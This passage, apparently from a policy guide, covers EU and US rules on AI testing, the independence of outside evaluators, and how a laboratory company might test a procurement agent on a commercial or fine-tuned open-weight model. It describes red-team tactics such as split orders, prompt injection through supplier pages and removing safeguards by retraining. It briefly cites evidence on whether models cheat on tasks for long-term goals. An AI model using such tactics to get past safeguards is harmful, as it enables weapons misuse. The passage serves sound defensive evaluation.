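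The AI Act has separate rules, which take effect later, for companies that deploy systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring or the safety of a water supply. Ordering laboratory supplies isn't one of those uses, but the water utility in the earlier example would need to look at these rules closely.

A company can also become a provider under the AI Act by modifying a model. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes. The Commission says that its guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its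 own assessment.

### The federal position in December 2026

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on those developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

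In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but its full text had not been published. The original bill already preserves state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under either version, a state could therefore require companies like the laboratory company to test.

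The federal arrangements are voluntary for now. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September 2026. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The pledges don't extend to the companies' customers.

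The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has also written voluntary guidance on misuse. Its January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is mainly for developers. It recommends that they work out how someone could misuse a model, measure and manage that risk before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. A deployer could borrow the first step by writing down who might misuse its agent and what access they would have.

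### How independent outside testers are

Outside evaluators are supposed to correct for a developer's incentive to find its own model safe, but NPR's account gives several reasons they may not do this well.

Time is one constraint on outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

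A finding of no danger after four days is worth less, because the other 16 might have revealed one.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's Code gives some protection to evaluators who get access after release. Signatories may not retaliate against them for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

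Some evaluators have commercial ties to the companies whose AI they test. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a partnership with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the possible conflict of interest.

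METR has disclosed its own ties to AI companies. It works with unreleased models and uses AI products for free, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people who worked on the evaluation had close friends or partners at AI companies. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It has also adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosing the ties helps readers allow for them but doesn't remove them.

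Evaluators without such ties may be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the developers. The Illinois act bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's partnership or METR's free computing would count.

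Even a fully independent evaluator can't be sure that its results hold outside the settings it tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to make results informative beyond those settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as testers move from a model to a system and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Enterprise products are moving toward systems with several agents.

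Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who complained about poor transparency, still considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. That evidence is reassuring about loss of control but not about misuse.

### Dividing the work for the procurement agent

The laboratory company should start with the developer's system card, because it can't repeat the tests of dangerous capabilities. It needs four facts from the card:

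- whether the card covers the exact model that it is buying
- whether testers removed the refusals, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped
- which attacker the tests assumed, since a trial with novices leaves open what a trained technician could do
- how much time and access the outside evaluators had, and who paid them

If the developer says it could not rule out meaningful help with a weapon, the company should assume that the model can give such help whenever its safeguards fail. It then has to find out how those safeguards work in the product it will use. The company should ask the developer:

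- Do the filters described in the card also run on the service that the agent uses, or only on the developer's own chat product?
- Can the company attach an anonymous code for each employee, so that the developer's monitoring can tell one technician from another?
- If the company chooses not to let the developer store its requests, does some of the monitoring stop?
- Whom will the developer contact if it sees something suspicious, and how quickly?
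- How much notice will it give before it changes the model or its filters?

The second question matters most if the company's main threat is an insider.

The company should concentrate its own tests on what the agent can reach. It can first run the 600 kinds of order against the purchasing system, then repeat a sample through the agent, with testers who split orders, rename items or ask for delivery to a private address. It should also test hidden instructions in supplier pages, long conversations and orders that look suspicious only in combination. A few plainly improper requests are enough to confirm that the developer's filters are switched on, and the company does not need to ask for a working weapons plan.

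Each later change calls for a different retest:

| What changes | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model or alters its default settings | Reads the new system card and repeats the full set of agent tests |
| The developer changes its filters or monitoring | Asks the safeguard questions again and repeats the refusal checks |
| The agent gets a new tool | Tests the tool with those that bring in outside text or take actions that are hard to reverse |
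| The spending limit, approvers or users change | Repeats the 600 orders, with new cases for the new rules |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak for the model, or the company has a near miss | Adds that case to its tests and checks earlier records for similar ones |
| Nothing visible changes for three months | Repeats a small fixed sample, in case the developer has changed something unannounced |

The three-month interval is only a suggestion, and a company whose agent controls something more dangerous should choose a shorter one.

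### The same agent on a fine-tuned open-weight model

Now suppose the company downloads an open-weight model instead and fine-tunes it on its own records. The model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation for training computation is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the original model. The company fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 300,000th of the original amount. The EU's line is one third, so the company is below it by a factor of 100,000 and doesn't become the model's provider.

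The original model is also below the thresholds in all four sets of rules, so they don't require its developer to test it for catastrophic misuse unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. If the developer meets the Commission's conditions for open-source models, it may not have to give the company documentation either. The model could therefore go from training to daily use in a laboratory without these rules requiring anyone to check whether it can help make a weapon.

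The practical work moves to the company anyway:

| Task | Commercial model | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous capabilities | The developer | The original developer may have tested its own version, but only the company can arrange tests of the new one |
| Filtering requests and answers | Mostly the developer | The company |
| Noticing a suspicious user | The developer and the company | The company alone |
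| Protecting the weights | The developer | The company, for its own version |
| Controlling when the model changes | The developer | The company |

The last row is an advantage, since nobody can replace the company's model without telling it. The company also has the access a developer would have, so it can test the model without filters, but it lacks a developer's specialists.

The company's choice of training data largely determines how serious this is. If it fine-tunes the model only on old purchase orders, it has little reason to expect better advice on experiments. If it adds years of notes on failed experiments, it may produce its own model C. Its scientists could check by writing 200 harmless troubleshooting questions, keeping them out of the training data, and testing the model on them before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 40% to 70% correct would be far too large to be due to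 chance. The company should then run a public test of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, on both versions and call in a specialist evaluator. It could also leave the laboratory notes out of the training data, since an agent that orders supplies doesn't need them.

The company should also repeat its refusal tests after fine-tuning, but passing them provides only limited reassurance. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper estimates that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that about 15,000 uncensored models are available on Hugging Face. A technician who wants an ordinary model without refusals therefore doesn't need to steal the company's copy. The copy is worth stealing only if the company's training has made it better at something dangerous, which is another reason to measure how training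 changed it.

If the company does hire an evaluator, it will choose and pay the organisation that judges its work, as developers do. It could follow two of Illinois' rules by choosing an evaluator with no financial interest in the company and making the fee independent of the result. The contract should also allow enough time for testing and give the evaluator the fine-tuned weights, the harness and a test copy of the purchasing system together.
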